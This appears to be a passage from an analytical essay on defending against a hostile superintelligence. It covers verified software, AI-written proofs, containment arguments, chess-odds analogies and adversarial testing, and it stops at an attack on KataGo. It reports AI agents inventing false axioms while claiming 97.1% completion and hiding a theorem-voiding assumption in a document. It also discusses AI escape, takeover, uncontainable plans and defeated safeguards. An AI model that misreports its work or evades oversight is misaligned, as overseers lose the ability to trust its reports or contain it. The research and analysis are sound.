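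Rabin's security proof also assumes that the attacker only reads ciphertexts. If the attacker can get the receiver to decrypt chosen numbers and can see the answers, the receiver does the job of the proof's hypothetical decrypting machine, and the attacker can find the key by following the steps of the proof.

### What a proof about software covers

Most attacks on working systems exploit flaws in software, and here too a proof can replace a search for flaws. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is a minimal version of the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved, with a computer checking every step, that seL4's 8,700 lines of C code always follow its specification, a precise mathematical description of what the kernel should do.

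Because the proof covers all inputs, it covers those that only a superintelligence would think to try. For example, it rules out buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, made no mistakes. seL4's developers later checked the compiled machine code and proved that the specification implies security properties, such as keeping secrets from leaking between programs. By 2018 the kernel had about 10,000 lines of code and more than 500,000 lines of proof, according to *Verification of the GCC-generated binary of the seL4 microkernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2018).

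seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists seven unproved assumptions, including that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code are correct, that about 1,200 lines of startup code leave the machine in a good state, and that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. The proofs also assume that the hardware works as the model predicts, but Rowhammer breaks that assumption by changing memory that no program wrote to.

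The proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the model includes every channel through which information could escape. The developers write that "we know this not to be the case", because the model leaves out timing. Spectre exploits a timing channel.

The developers see the list as an advantage, since a reviewer can examine a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines. That seems right, but the list may be incomplete. The developers had to work out by hand which conditions to prove about the kernel's use of its own memory, and the proof checker could not detect whether they had missed one.

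### How verified software does under test

Testers have searched hard for flaws in several verified programs. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah published results from Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs and checks whether compilers crash on them or produce different results. They found bugs in all eleven compilers they tested and reported 325. One was CompCert, which has a proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code specifies. Csmith found six errors in CompCert's front end, which had no proof at the time. Two more bugs came from the description of the processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number. But Csmith found no wrong output from the proved middle stages, where it had found bugs in every other compiler. seL4's developers cite this as a concrete measure of what proofs achieve.

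*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three formally verified programs that run across many computers at once and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong answers. According to a passage quoted in Faria's *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), the bugs were at the interfaces between verified code and other components, namely the specifications, the code connecting the programs to the operating system, and the tools. A specification can also require the wrong behavior. MIT's course notes, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, give the example of whether a system guarantees that it will carry out each request at most once.

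In the newest test, one AI attacked code that another had written. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) described how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a common compression library, in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, and then proved the new version correct. The main theorem is that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for inputs under one gibibyte, and its proof takes about 32,000 lines, according to AI Engineer (2026). A researcher who writes as kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, removed the proofs and had a Claude agent attack the code without telling the agent that it had been verified. The agent found a flaw in the part that reads archive files, which the proofs had not covered, and a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on.

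| Software | Effort spent searching | Flaws in the proved part | Flaws elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | About six years of processor time | None | 8, plus a few crashes |
| Three distributed systems (Fonseca and colleagues) | Over eight months on the core protocols | None | 16 |
| Compression library (kirancodes) | 105 million test runs in about 19 hours | None | 2 |

Critics would discount the zeros on their own, since neither random programs nor a 2026 AI agent is a superintelligence. But a proof gives a reason to expect the zeros to continue against a better attacker. The last column is more worrying, because each of these modest searches found flaws next to the proved code, some of them serious.

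### Proofs written by AI

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) observes that verified software has stayed rare because people had to write the proofs by hand. Early in 2026, AI widened the gap between written and verified code. In February, de Moura (2026) noted in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that Google and Microsoft reported 25–30% of their new code as AI-generated, and wrote that "No one is formally verifying the result."

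That was already starting to change. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) reported that Claude wrote about 6,000 lines of proof for part of a compiler. An earlier proof of about 4,200 lines had taken experts several months. In July, *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reported that AI agents had written the code and proofs for a collection of security software, including programs for private networks and encrypted web connections.

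In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) then turned to code that people already depend on. Their system proved the correctness of curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library used by the messaging app Signal, in 11.4 hours for $466.99. The library's developers had reported that this took three people five months. The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because humans had already supplied the top-level specifications, a library of trusted facts and the order in which to prove things. The system verified another library, which nobody had verified before, in 15 minutes for $4.14.

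In the largest of these projects, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify the whole kernel of xv6, a small operating system for teaching. Their proof starts from the official description of xv6's RISC-V processor and applies to the exact bytes that the machine loads, so it does not assume that the compiler is correct. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code. The proof has about 1.6 million lines and took 102 days, including the time to build the method. It shows, among other things, that the kernel stays intact whatever program a user runs on it, but not that programs are unable to learn each other's secrets.

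Trying to prove a system correct also exposes bad assumptions. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6, an operating system they had not designed with proofs in mind. One bug had stayed hidden because people had tested xv6 only on an emulator whose default setting differs from the official one. They also found an error in the official processor description that let one processor revive a memory mapping another had just deleted.

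But agents can produce proofs that rest on false assumptions. An early version of Sun and colleagues' system reported 97.1% of its task complete. An audit found that 11 proofs relied on axioms (statements accepted without proof) the agent had invented, and ten of those axioms were false. The prompt prohibited adding axioms, but nothing enforced the rule. In the later run, which had automatic checks, the agent added none.

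Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem that files survive a power failure assumed that the machine started each time with a fresh copy of the original disk, which made the theorem empty. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished.

Demski worried that AIs might supply poor versions of the defenses meant to stop them. Proof checking limits the damage they could do, because the checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it, so even an untrustworthy AI can supply useful proofs. Someone trustworthy still has to read what the proof claims. For xv6's main theorem, that means reading 4,627 lines of definitions, plus about 21,000 lines describing the processor. The definitions alone, which also cover some user programs and devices, are about 70% as long as the kernel, so even a careful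 reader has many chances to miss something.

The amount of verified code remains small. Lean (2026), the project behind the Lean language, lists work on Microsoft's core cryptographic library and verified code that Amazon has deployed to protect personal data. Both are important, but they are only parts of larger systems. The Android phone system contains about 5 million lines in the programming language Rust alone, roughly 750 times as many as xv6. Making proofs easier to produce will probably close much of that gap, though the agents needed human help with the overall design, and large systems require more design.

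### Ruling out one kind of flaw everywhere

Memory-safe programming languages guarantee much less than a full proof but cover far more code. C and C++ let a program read or write outside the memory it should use, and attackers have exploited such mistakes for decades. Except in sections the programmer marks as unsafe, Rust's compiler rejects code that could make these mistakes, so nobody has to predict how an attacker would use them.

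In November 2025, Google's *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that memory-safety flaws had fallen below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time, against an industry norm of about 70%. The yearly number of these flaws had already fallen from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). Android's older C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines. Google had found one such flaw in 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million, and found it before release.

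An estimate based on a single flaw is uncertain, but not enough to change the conclusion. If flaws turn up at random, one in 5 million lines is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.1 per million, still some 900 times lower than for C and C++. A more serious problem is that people have had much longer to search the old code, so some of the gap may reflect flaws in the Rust code that nobody has found yet. About 4% of the Rust code is in unsafe sections, where the compiler's guarantee is weaker. The one known flaw was a buffer overflow, and Vander Stoep reports that Android's memory allocator would have made it unexploitable.

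Memory safety does not address the other 80% or more of Android's vulnerabilities, such as a program that checks the wrong permission. A superintelligence would presumably target those.

### Barriers, isolation and diversity

An attacker of any intelligence also needs a path to the target. No network attack, including one that nobody has invented yet, can reach a computer that is never connected to a network. But a useful system needs some paths. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian centrifuges whose controllers had no internet connection. People apparently carried it in on USB drives.

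Where a path has to stay open, the defender can put a checkpoint on it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) argues that checkpoints should follow fixed rules wherever possible, and warns against relying on an AI model as the guard. A fixed rule that covers a forbidden request blocks it every time, but an attacker can keep trying against a model that refuses 99% of such requests. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and with 500 attempts it is over 99%. A smart attacker would do better, since it would not choose its attempts at random.

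Verified kernels make good barriers between programs, and seL4's developers recommend theirs for running critical programs next to untrusted ones. But a verified barrier still has any openings its specification allows. In the verified version of xv6, a user can run an unknown program in a sandbox that prevents it from changing files, except those already open to it. The program can still print anything on the screen, and the sandbox doesn't protect whoever reads it.

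Diversity is a weaker defense. If two systems each fail 1% of the time, independently, they fail together only once in 10,000 times. Real designs are rarely so independent. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programs written separately to the same specification often failed on the same inputs. The Utah group saw no such overlap between unrelated compilers, so failures are sometimes independent. But Spectre affected processors from Intel, AMD and ARM because all three had adopted the same idea for making processors faster. Diversity still makes an attacker do the work several times, which would hinder a human group much more than a superintelligence.

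### Where the designer's foresight goes

A proof removes some of the need for foresight. The people who verified seL4 did not have to list the ways of causing a buffer overflow, and a superintelligence could not find one they had missed. This is an exception to the objection's first premise, that people design defenses against the attacks they can imagine.

However, designers still need most of that foresight when they specify what the system should do and describe the machine it runs on. A specification can leave out something important, and human attackers have had the most success exploiting what the description of the machine leaves out. Of the six historical cases from DES to Spectre, a proof that the software met its specification would have prevented only return-oriented programming, by ruling out the flaw that the attack needs to get started. Sun and colleagues state that their proofs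 do not cover side channels, so a library could pass all their checks and still leak its keys to Kocher's timing attack, thirty years after he published it. Designers can add a leak to the model only once someone knows about it.

Critics then ask how likely the assumptions are to hold. Someone who is 98% sure of each of seL4's seven assumptions (an invented figure), and treats them as independent, should be about 87% sure that all seven hold. Nobody could reasonably be nearly that confident in an ordinary operating system, which has millions of lines of code that could each be wrong. But one of the seven assumptions is that the hardware works as the model predicts, and chip behavior that nobody has noticed yet could make it false.

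Buterin's forecast that software defense will eventually win is most plausible for the proved part of a system, where better AI helps the defender complete the proof without giving the attacker more flaws to find. A superintelligent attacker would keep its advantage in the hardware and the specification until a defender understood them about as well as it did.

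## What can be predicted about a smarter opponent: arguments from 1993 to 2025

A defender has to estimate how much a superintelligence could do by understanding hardware and software better than people do, even though the defender is less intelligent than the superintelligence.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, met this problem early in his career, when he tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else". Vinge's recollection is quoted in *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI safety. Vinge (1993) generalized the problem in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, writing that the arrival of superhuman intelligence, which he expected between 2005 and 2030, would be a point "where our models must be discarded".

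In the same essay, though, Vinge predicted that nobody could keep such a being locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have a year to think for every 32 seconds that passed for the masters, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind that is faster than a human's but otherwise no better. Strong superhumanity would require a better kind of mind, since he doubted that a thousand years of high-speed thinking would give a dog's mind any human insight.

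### The result can be easier to predict than the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky used chess to illustrate the difficulty of predicting a smarter opponent. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. To build a machine that played better than they did, its programmers had to give up on foreseeing its moves. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected that someone could in theory work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. They could, but they would be running Deep Blue very slowly. It examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search.

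People can still predict how the game will end. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. In any position he would guess the same move for either of them, the one that looks best to him. His belief that Kasparov is the better player amounts to a prediction that Kasparov will win.

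His other example is a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but can predict that they will arrive, knowing that the friend wants to get there, plans well and knows the streets. If a flood has cut off every road to the airport, though, the friend's skill makes no difference. Much of the dispute about a hostile superintelligence is over whether any sequence of actions would take it from its starting position to control of the world.

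An example from Arbital matters for how defenders estimate risk. Suppose you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make next, and a second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is bad news if Deep Blue makes it, because it probably found something you missed, but good news if RandomBlue does, because the move is probably a blunder.

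A risk assessment that lists possible attacks and gives each a probability treats the attacker a little like RandomBlue. Even if every probability is reasonable, the estimate of the total risk could be far too low, because a skilled attacker chooses the attacks that the defender has underestimated.

### Strategies a defender would not recognize

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain. A strong chess program's play is uncontainable for a novice, because the program may make moves the novice never considered, but the novice knows that it will not knock the board over. An agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than people, since even a program that is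 worse than them overall can surprise them by searching options they find hard to explore.

Strong cognitive uncontainability is worse for the defender. The agent knows facts that the observer lacks, and it uses them in strategies that the observer would not recognize as successful even after seeing them. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house might think of running river water through it. If they saw a drawing of an air conditioner, without an explanation or a working model, they would have no reason to expect it to cool anything. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives a version of this example in which people of the tenth century try to set an upper limit on twentieth-century technology. They would presumably have set it much too low.

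Rowhammer, the memory attack from 2014, is a small modern case. A programmer in 2005 who read the attacking program would have seen it repeatedly read the same few addresses, and would have had no reason to think this could change data elsewhere. The explanation takes only a paragraph, so the programmer could have understood it and was only missing a fact.

If defenders merely fail to think of an attack, it may help to have people inspect an AI's proposed actions before it takes them. Under strong uncontainability, the inspectors would approve the harmful plan because they would not recognize it as harmful.

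The air conditioner example also suggests a limit on a superintelligence's advantage. People learned the physics behind air conditioning through centuries of experiments. A superintelligence could probably learn more from existing data than people have, but where the data do not exist, it would have to run experiments too. Those take time and equipment, and a defender might notice them.

### Rich domains and closed ones

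Neither kind of uncontainability holds everywhere. A perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against an adult who knows the basic strategy, because the adult can play perfectly too. Arbital calls a domain rich if more computing power keeps yielding better solutions. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, since players can explore all of it. A problem is also not rich if it has only one good solution and wrong guesses give no hint about where to look next. Guessing a random 128-bit key is such a problem. No order of guessing is better than any other, and trying every key at a billion billion guesses a second would take about 11 trillion years.

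According to *What is Vinge's principle?*, a domain must be rich if people keep discovering better strategies in it. Computer networks easily meet this test, since people wrote most of their rules and still took decades to find some of the attacks those rules allowed. Biology meets it too, and strong uncontainability is more plausible in biology because people did not write its rules and know only some of them.

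Persuasion is harder to classify. Arbital considers human psychology a rich domain, and swindlers still find new methods after thousands of years. But the test shows only that better strategies exist, not how much better they are. The best possible argument for handing over a password might work nearly every time, or only slightly more often than a good con artist's.

Defenders have some choice over the domain of the contest. Designing a pathogen is a problem in biology, but getting it through an air filter is mostly a problem in the mechanics of small particles, where much less remains to be discovered. A commenter under *Expected Creative Surprises*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, similarly argued that the only way to avoid losing money to someone who may know more than you is to refuse some of the bets.

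A domain is also closed only if nothing outside it can affect the outcome. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe program that uses its own circuits as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its human opponent. The example is far-fetched, but like the side channels, it illustrates that a computer is a physical object as well as a set of rules.

### A proof that exact prediction is impossible

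Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned Vinge's idea into a short proof in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He argues that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

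In a rich enough domain, the argument rules out predicting all of a smarter opponent's decisions precisely and consistently. Some individual decisions can still be predictable, and even a weak chess player can often guess that a grandmaster will recapture a queen. The argument fails in closed domains, where a person can match perfect play.

Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can still do better than chance, and he quotes people who are more optimistic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects competing superintelligences to follow economic logic in some respects. The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks people can at least rule out some futures using the laws of physics.

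A defender can often manage without exact prediction. Let *A* be the set of actions open to an attacker. To predict the attacker, the defender has to name the action it will take. To bound the attacker, the defender has to show that

result(*a*) is acceptable for every *a* in *A*,

which doesn't require any guess about which action the attacker would prefer. The proof that the seL4 kernel has no buffer overflows is a bound of this kind. Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. That seems too strong, because the proof does not show that such bounds are impossible. Uncontainability is the bigger threat to them, since it makes it likely that the defender's version of *A* leaves some actions out.

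### What the halting problem rules out

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, a question known as the halting problem. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used this result to argue that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle.

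Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a checker that can decide, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm humans. They then describe a program that first runs another program, *T*, which cannot affect the outside world, and harms humans if and only if *T* stops. A perfect checker could therefore be used to solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program eventually stops. No algorithm can do this, so no perfect checker exists. To apply this result to a superintelligence, they assume that it can run any program.

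The theorem is correct, but it only rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every program. Someone might still be able to prove a particular program safe. A later result about one of the paper's examples, the busy beaver, shows the difference. A busy beaver is a program that writes as many symbols before stopping as any program of its size can, and no general method can identify the busy beavers of every size. In 2021 mathematicians had not settled the question even for very simple machines with five internal states, because nobody could prove that about 40 of them would run forever. In 2024 an online group called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

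Containment, as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, also means letting the machine act whenever it would do no harm. So their theorem doesn't rule out a checker that sometimes blocks harmless programs. Rust's compiler works this way, rejecting some safe code. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and poverty, where its input is the state of the whole world. This is a good point about a superintelligence that people want to use, but it matters less to a defender who only wants to keep a hostile one out of a water plant and can restrict the plant's controls without restricting the AI.

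They also assume that the AI's programming language includes an operation that harms humans. Physical barriers, filters and verified software are all attempts to deny an attacker that operation. d/acc depends on whether these defenses succeed, and the theorem has no bearing on that.

### Ratings, and what a handicap does to them

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, which turn Yudkowsky's "Kasparov wins" into a number. If the stronger player's rating is *d* points higher, the weaker player's expected score per game is

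expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. For a gap of 800 points this is 1/(1 + 10²) = 1/101, or about 1%. A gap of 400 leaves the weaker side about 9%, and a gap of 1,200 leaves it 0.1%.

A player with an expected score of 1% can still win. ChessBase's *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026) describes a young Thai player's win over Andrey Esipenko, a leading grandmaster. If Esipenko's strength was about 2700, the boy's expected score under the formula was 0.8%. His true chance was probably better, since young players' ratings often lag behind their ability.

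The formula becomes less trustworthy for much larger gaps. The blogger titotal, in *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, estimated an amateur's chance of beating the engine Stockfish at 1 in 1.3 million, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,450 points. titotal thought the real chance was even lower, roughly the chance of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish's code, a way of winning that the rating system does not model.

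All this assumes an equal start. Chess players have long evened out mismatches by playing "at odds", where the stronger side starts without some of its pieces. Since about 2024, volunteers have developed versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero for odds games, and strong humans have played them many times. *Blitz* here means a few minutes per player for the whole game, and *classical* means 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move.

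| What Leela gave up | Human opponents | Humans' share of the points |
|---|---|---|
| A knight, blitz | Players in the world top 50, 80 games | 4% |
| A rook, blitz | Players in the world top 50, 59 games | 25% |
| A rook, classical | Club players to international masters, average rating 2166, 31 games | 29% |
| Its queen, in return for a knight, blitz | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, 34 games | 59% |

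Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the engines, reports the top players' results at knight odds in a forum post, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025). He also reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, then lost 13 games out of 16. The rook results are from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Xiong's result is from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), a contest with a $300 prize in which nobody else had a winning score.

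The Elo formula can convert a handicap into rating points. In Jerusalem, Leela played without a rook and scored 22 out of 31 against opposition rated 2166. That is the expected score for a player rated 155 points higher, so Leela performed at 2321, about the level of a good master. Kaufman estimates that, at classical speed, a human rated about 2400 would score 50% against Leela with an extra rook. By the formula, a player rated 2000 would then score about 9% with the same handicap, and a player rated 2800 about 91%. Without the handicap, even the world champion would have almost no chance of winning a game.

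The humans' thinking time mattered a great deal. In the blitz games at rook odds, Leela's performance rating was 2909, nearly 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. Leela moved at blitz speed in both, so the difference comes mainly from how long the humans had to think. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) reports that Benjamin, a grandmaster well outside the top 50, was leading 4–3 with one game left in a classical match at knight odds. Much stronger players were losing nearly every blitz game at the same odds.

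The humans who won in Jerusalem mostly did so by exchanging pieces until few were left, which reduced the number of things that could go wrong. Leela kept positions complicated and waited for mistakes. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, by the website's measure, and some players lost with 92%. A forum member in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) explained that an extra rook protects the human much less than an extra queen, because after one slip that loses a piece, the human has only a small advantage left against a vastly stronger player.

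A handicap also matters less as the stronger side learns to play with it. titotal had found that Stockfish could not reliably win without its queen, but Stockfish had not been trained to play from a hopeless position against a fallible human. Leela's developers trained it to do this. Kaufman wrote in *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* (2025) that they had first expected one version to be an even match for strong online players when it started without one knight, but it was now crushing such players when it started without both knights.

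Some of the online figures probably overstate the engine's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning stop playing or move to harder odds, while people who keep losing stay interested. Humans also tend to copy Leela's fast pace, which makes them play worse. The Jerusalem match is better evidence because the players competed for prize money and mostly used real boards.

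### Whether losing to a superintelligence is an easy call

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the chess argument to humanity as a whole. They think it is easy to predict that a superintelligence would win but do not claim to know how, just as a person can predict losing to a modern chess engine without knowing which moves it will play. They also compare humanity to the Aztecs, who could not have anticipated guns before the Spanish arrived.

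*The Futility of Intelligence*, by a critic, tests a claim by deleting the word "intelligence" and checking whether the meaning changes. "The AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology" becomes "the AI will invent nanotechnology", which is the same bare assertion. The test is somewhat unfair to chess predictions. "Kasparov will win because he is better" also names no mechanism, but thousands of rated games support it. There is no comparable record of superintelligences competing against societies, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to rely on analogies.

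The Aztec analogy is weaker than it looks, because the Spanish had tens of thousands of local allies and the help of a smallpox epidemic, as well as guns that surprised the Aztecs. But the Spanish need for allies gives little reason to think a superintelligence would fail, since the Spanish arrived without them and won them over, and a superintelligence might recruit human helpers too.

Arbital also extrapolates from games. It suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI with a protein synthesizer and a 72-hour head start might defeat the world's combined military forces, just as a superhuman Go player might beat the best human after giving them a two-stone head start. The Go example shows that skill can outweigh some disadvantage, but nobody knows how to compare a two-stone handicap with the disadvantage of facing the world's armies, so whether skill could outweigh the latter remains open.

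Most replies to Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence would plan far better than people, but argue that planning has limits.

#### Physical limits

Some things are impossible for any intelligence. Yampolskiy quotes the example that no agent should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, because people know the rules of chemistry and where they come from. Mathematics sets a similar limit on breaking the secrecy of a one-time pad. Such limits help defenders most when a defense depends on them directly. They give little reassurance about takeover in general, since hacking, engineered disease and persuasion require no new physics.

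#### Chaos

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for the research group AI Impacts, shows how quickly small uncertainties can grow. A ball bounces between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm, which stand 5 cm apart. Each bounce multiplies any error in the ball's position by at least 5. If someone knows the position to within the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ meters, then after 12 bounces the error is

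10⁻¹⁰ × 5¹² ≈ 0.024 meters,

or 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better. A superintelligence with instruments a million times more precise than a human player's would gain only eight or nine more bounces.

This limits plans that depend on long chains of exact prediction. However, Heninger also explains why some people are much better at pinball than others. Good players catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps where its path is predictable, so they avoid the chaotic part of the board. A superintelligence could similarly choose robust plans and correct them as it went along. Chaos might rule out steering an election through one well-timed rumor, but it would not stop anyone from exploiting a software flaw that works every time.

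#### Diminishing returns

Researchers disagree about how much more capable than humans AIs can become, as *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* notes. Even if intelligence has no ceiling, each further gain might accomplish less, as happens in an equal game of chess. Raising the stronger side's rating lead from 400 to 800 Elo points increases its expected score from 91% to 99%, and the next 400 points add less than one percentage point.

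But the same gain in skill helps much more when the stronger side starts behind. Kaufman expects the odds-playing engines to keep improving much faster than engines can in ordinary chess, where the best have little left to gain. A superintelligence that began with few resources would also start behind, so diminishing returns in equal contests are not a good reason to expect diminishing returns from its extra skill.

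#### Resources against skill

The best-supported reply is that a large enough material advantage beats skill. Xiong beat a chess engine that no human could challenge on equal terms, because the engine started without its queen while Xiong was missing only a knight. An AI that begins without money, factories or an army also starts far behind, and d/acc can be understood as an attempt to increase that handicap.

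Chess leaves out several things that matter here. Both players can see the whole board, neither can recruit the other's pieces, and the human knows from the first move that a game is under way. A superintelligence could hide its preparations and gather resources before anyone noticed. But unlike a chess player, who cannot add pieces during a game, a society can build new defenses or disconnect a system under attack. People also partly determine the AI's initial handicap, since every network, laboratory or weapon they let AI systems control reduces it.

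## Testing a defense against attackers weaker than the real one, 2017 to 2026

A society can test its defenses by attacking them, as banks do when they hire people to break into their networks. But no superintelligence is available to run such a test, so every tester is weaker than the opponent that d/acc's critics worry about. The assurance gap is the difference between what a defense withstood in testing and what its real adversary can do.

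### Three hundred attacks without a failure

Suppose testers attack a defense 300 times, each attempt independent of the others, and the defense holds every time. If each attack really had probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would make that chance smaller than 5%. Solving

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

gives *p* ≈ 0.0099, so they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Statisticians have a shortcut for this, the rule of three, which puts the limit at 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure. Three thousand trials would lower it to 0.1%.

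The limit holds only for attackers like those in the trials. Let *s* be the share of the real adversary's attacks that belong to kinds the testers never tried. The overall failure rate is then

(1 − *s*) × *p*(tried) + *s* × *p*(untried).

The 300 trials put the failure rate below 1% for the kinds of attack that were tried, but they don't measure it for untried kinds, where it could be as high as 100%. If 10% of attacks are of untried kinds (an invented figure), the overall failure rate could be as high as 10.9%. After three million trials without a failure, it could still be about 10%. An intelligent adversary also chooses how often to use untried kinds of attack. Once it finds one that works, it can use that attack every time, and the trials then place no limit on the overall failure rate.

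More trials help only if their attacks become more like the adversary's. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) warns that an adversary could always be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs unless the defender has a strong guarantee, such as a proof. But an attack the testers haven't tried may also fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly says that the limits of pre-release testing create uncertainty about whether an AI system has a dangerous hidden ability, but do not prove that it has one.

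### Thirty-two defenses for image classifiers

Researchers have measured the assurance gap most often in image classifiers, programs that label pictures. A change so slight that people hardly notice it can make a classifier mislabel a picture. Many researchers proposed defenses, but they often tested them only against attacks that others had already published. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense it has to beat.

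In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten schemes for spotting altered pictures, from seven papers published over the previous year. Many of the schemes missed altered pictures even when the attacker knew nothing about the defense. When Carlini and Wagner tailored their attacks to each scheme, all ten failed. The designers had looked for properties that altered pictures seemed to share, but an attacker could produce altered pictures without them.

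The two then worked with Anish Athalye on *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which covers nine defenses that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, seven of which failed. The usual attacks found damaging changes by calculating how the classifier's output would respond to a small change in each pixel. Some defenses stopped these attacks by making that calculation useless, but the damaging changes still existed, so the classifier was as vulnerable as before.

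By 2020, researchers knew they were supposed to test their own defenses with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested thirteen defenses whose designers had tried to do this, and got past all thirteen. No single strategy would have worked on every defense. Most of the designers had either not tried hard enough or tried the wrong attacks.

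In total, 30 of the 32 defenses failed. The nine from 2018 are the most useful for estimating how often a tested defense works, because the conference had accepted them and nobody had picked them for being weak. Seven of those nine failed. Nine is a small sample, though, and researchers who break defenses have some advantages over real attackers. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that an attack counts as a success if it breaks one version of one model under favorable conditions, while a defense is expected to work across many models and against attackers who adapt.

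The pattern has continued with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 defenses whose designers had reported almost no successful attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes such failures as a repeated finding.

### The weak program that beat KataGo

The classifiers in these studies were not much better than people at recognizing pictures, so it seemed possible that a far more capable system would be harder to fool. The board game Go is a good place to check this because its best programs are far stronger than any human, and an attacker can only place stones or pass.

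In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by playing millions of games against itself. They trained their own program against a frozen copy of KataGo. During training, their program could get the response of KataGo's neural network to any position, but it had no access to the network's internals.

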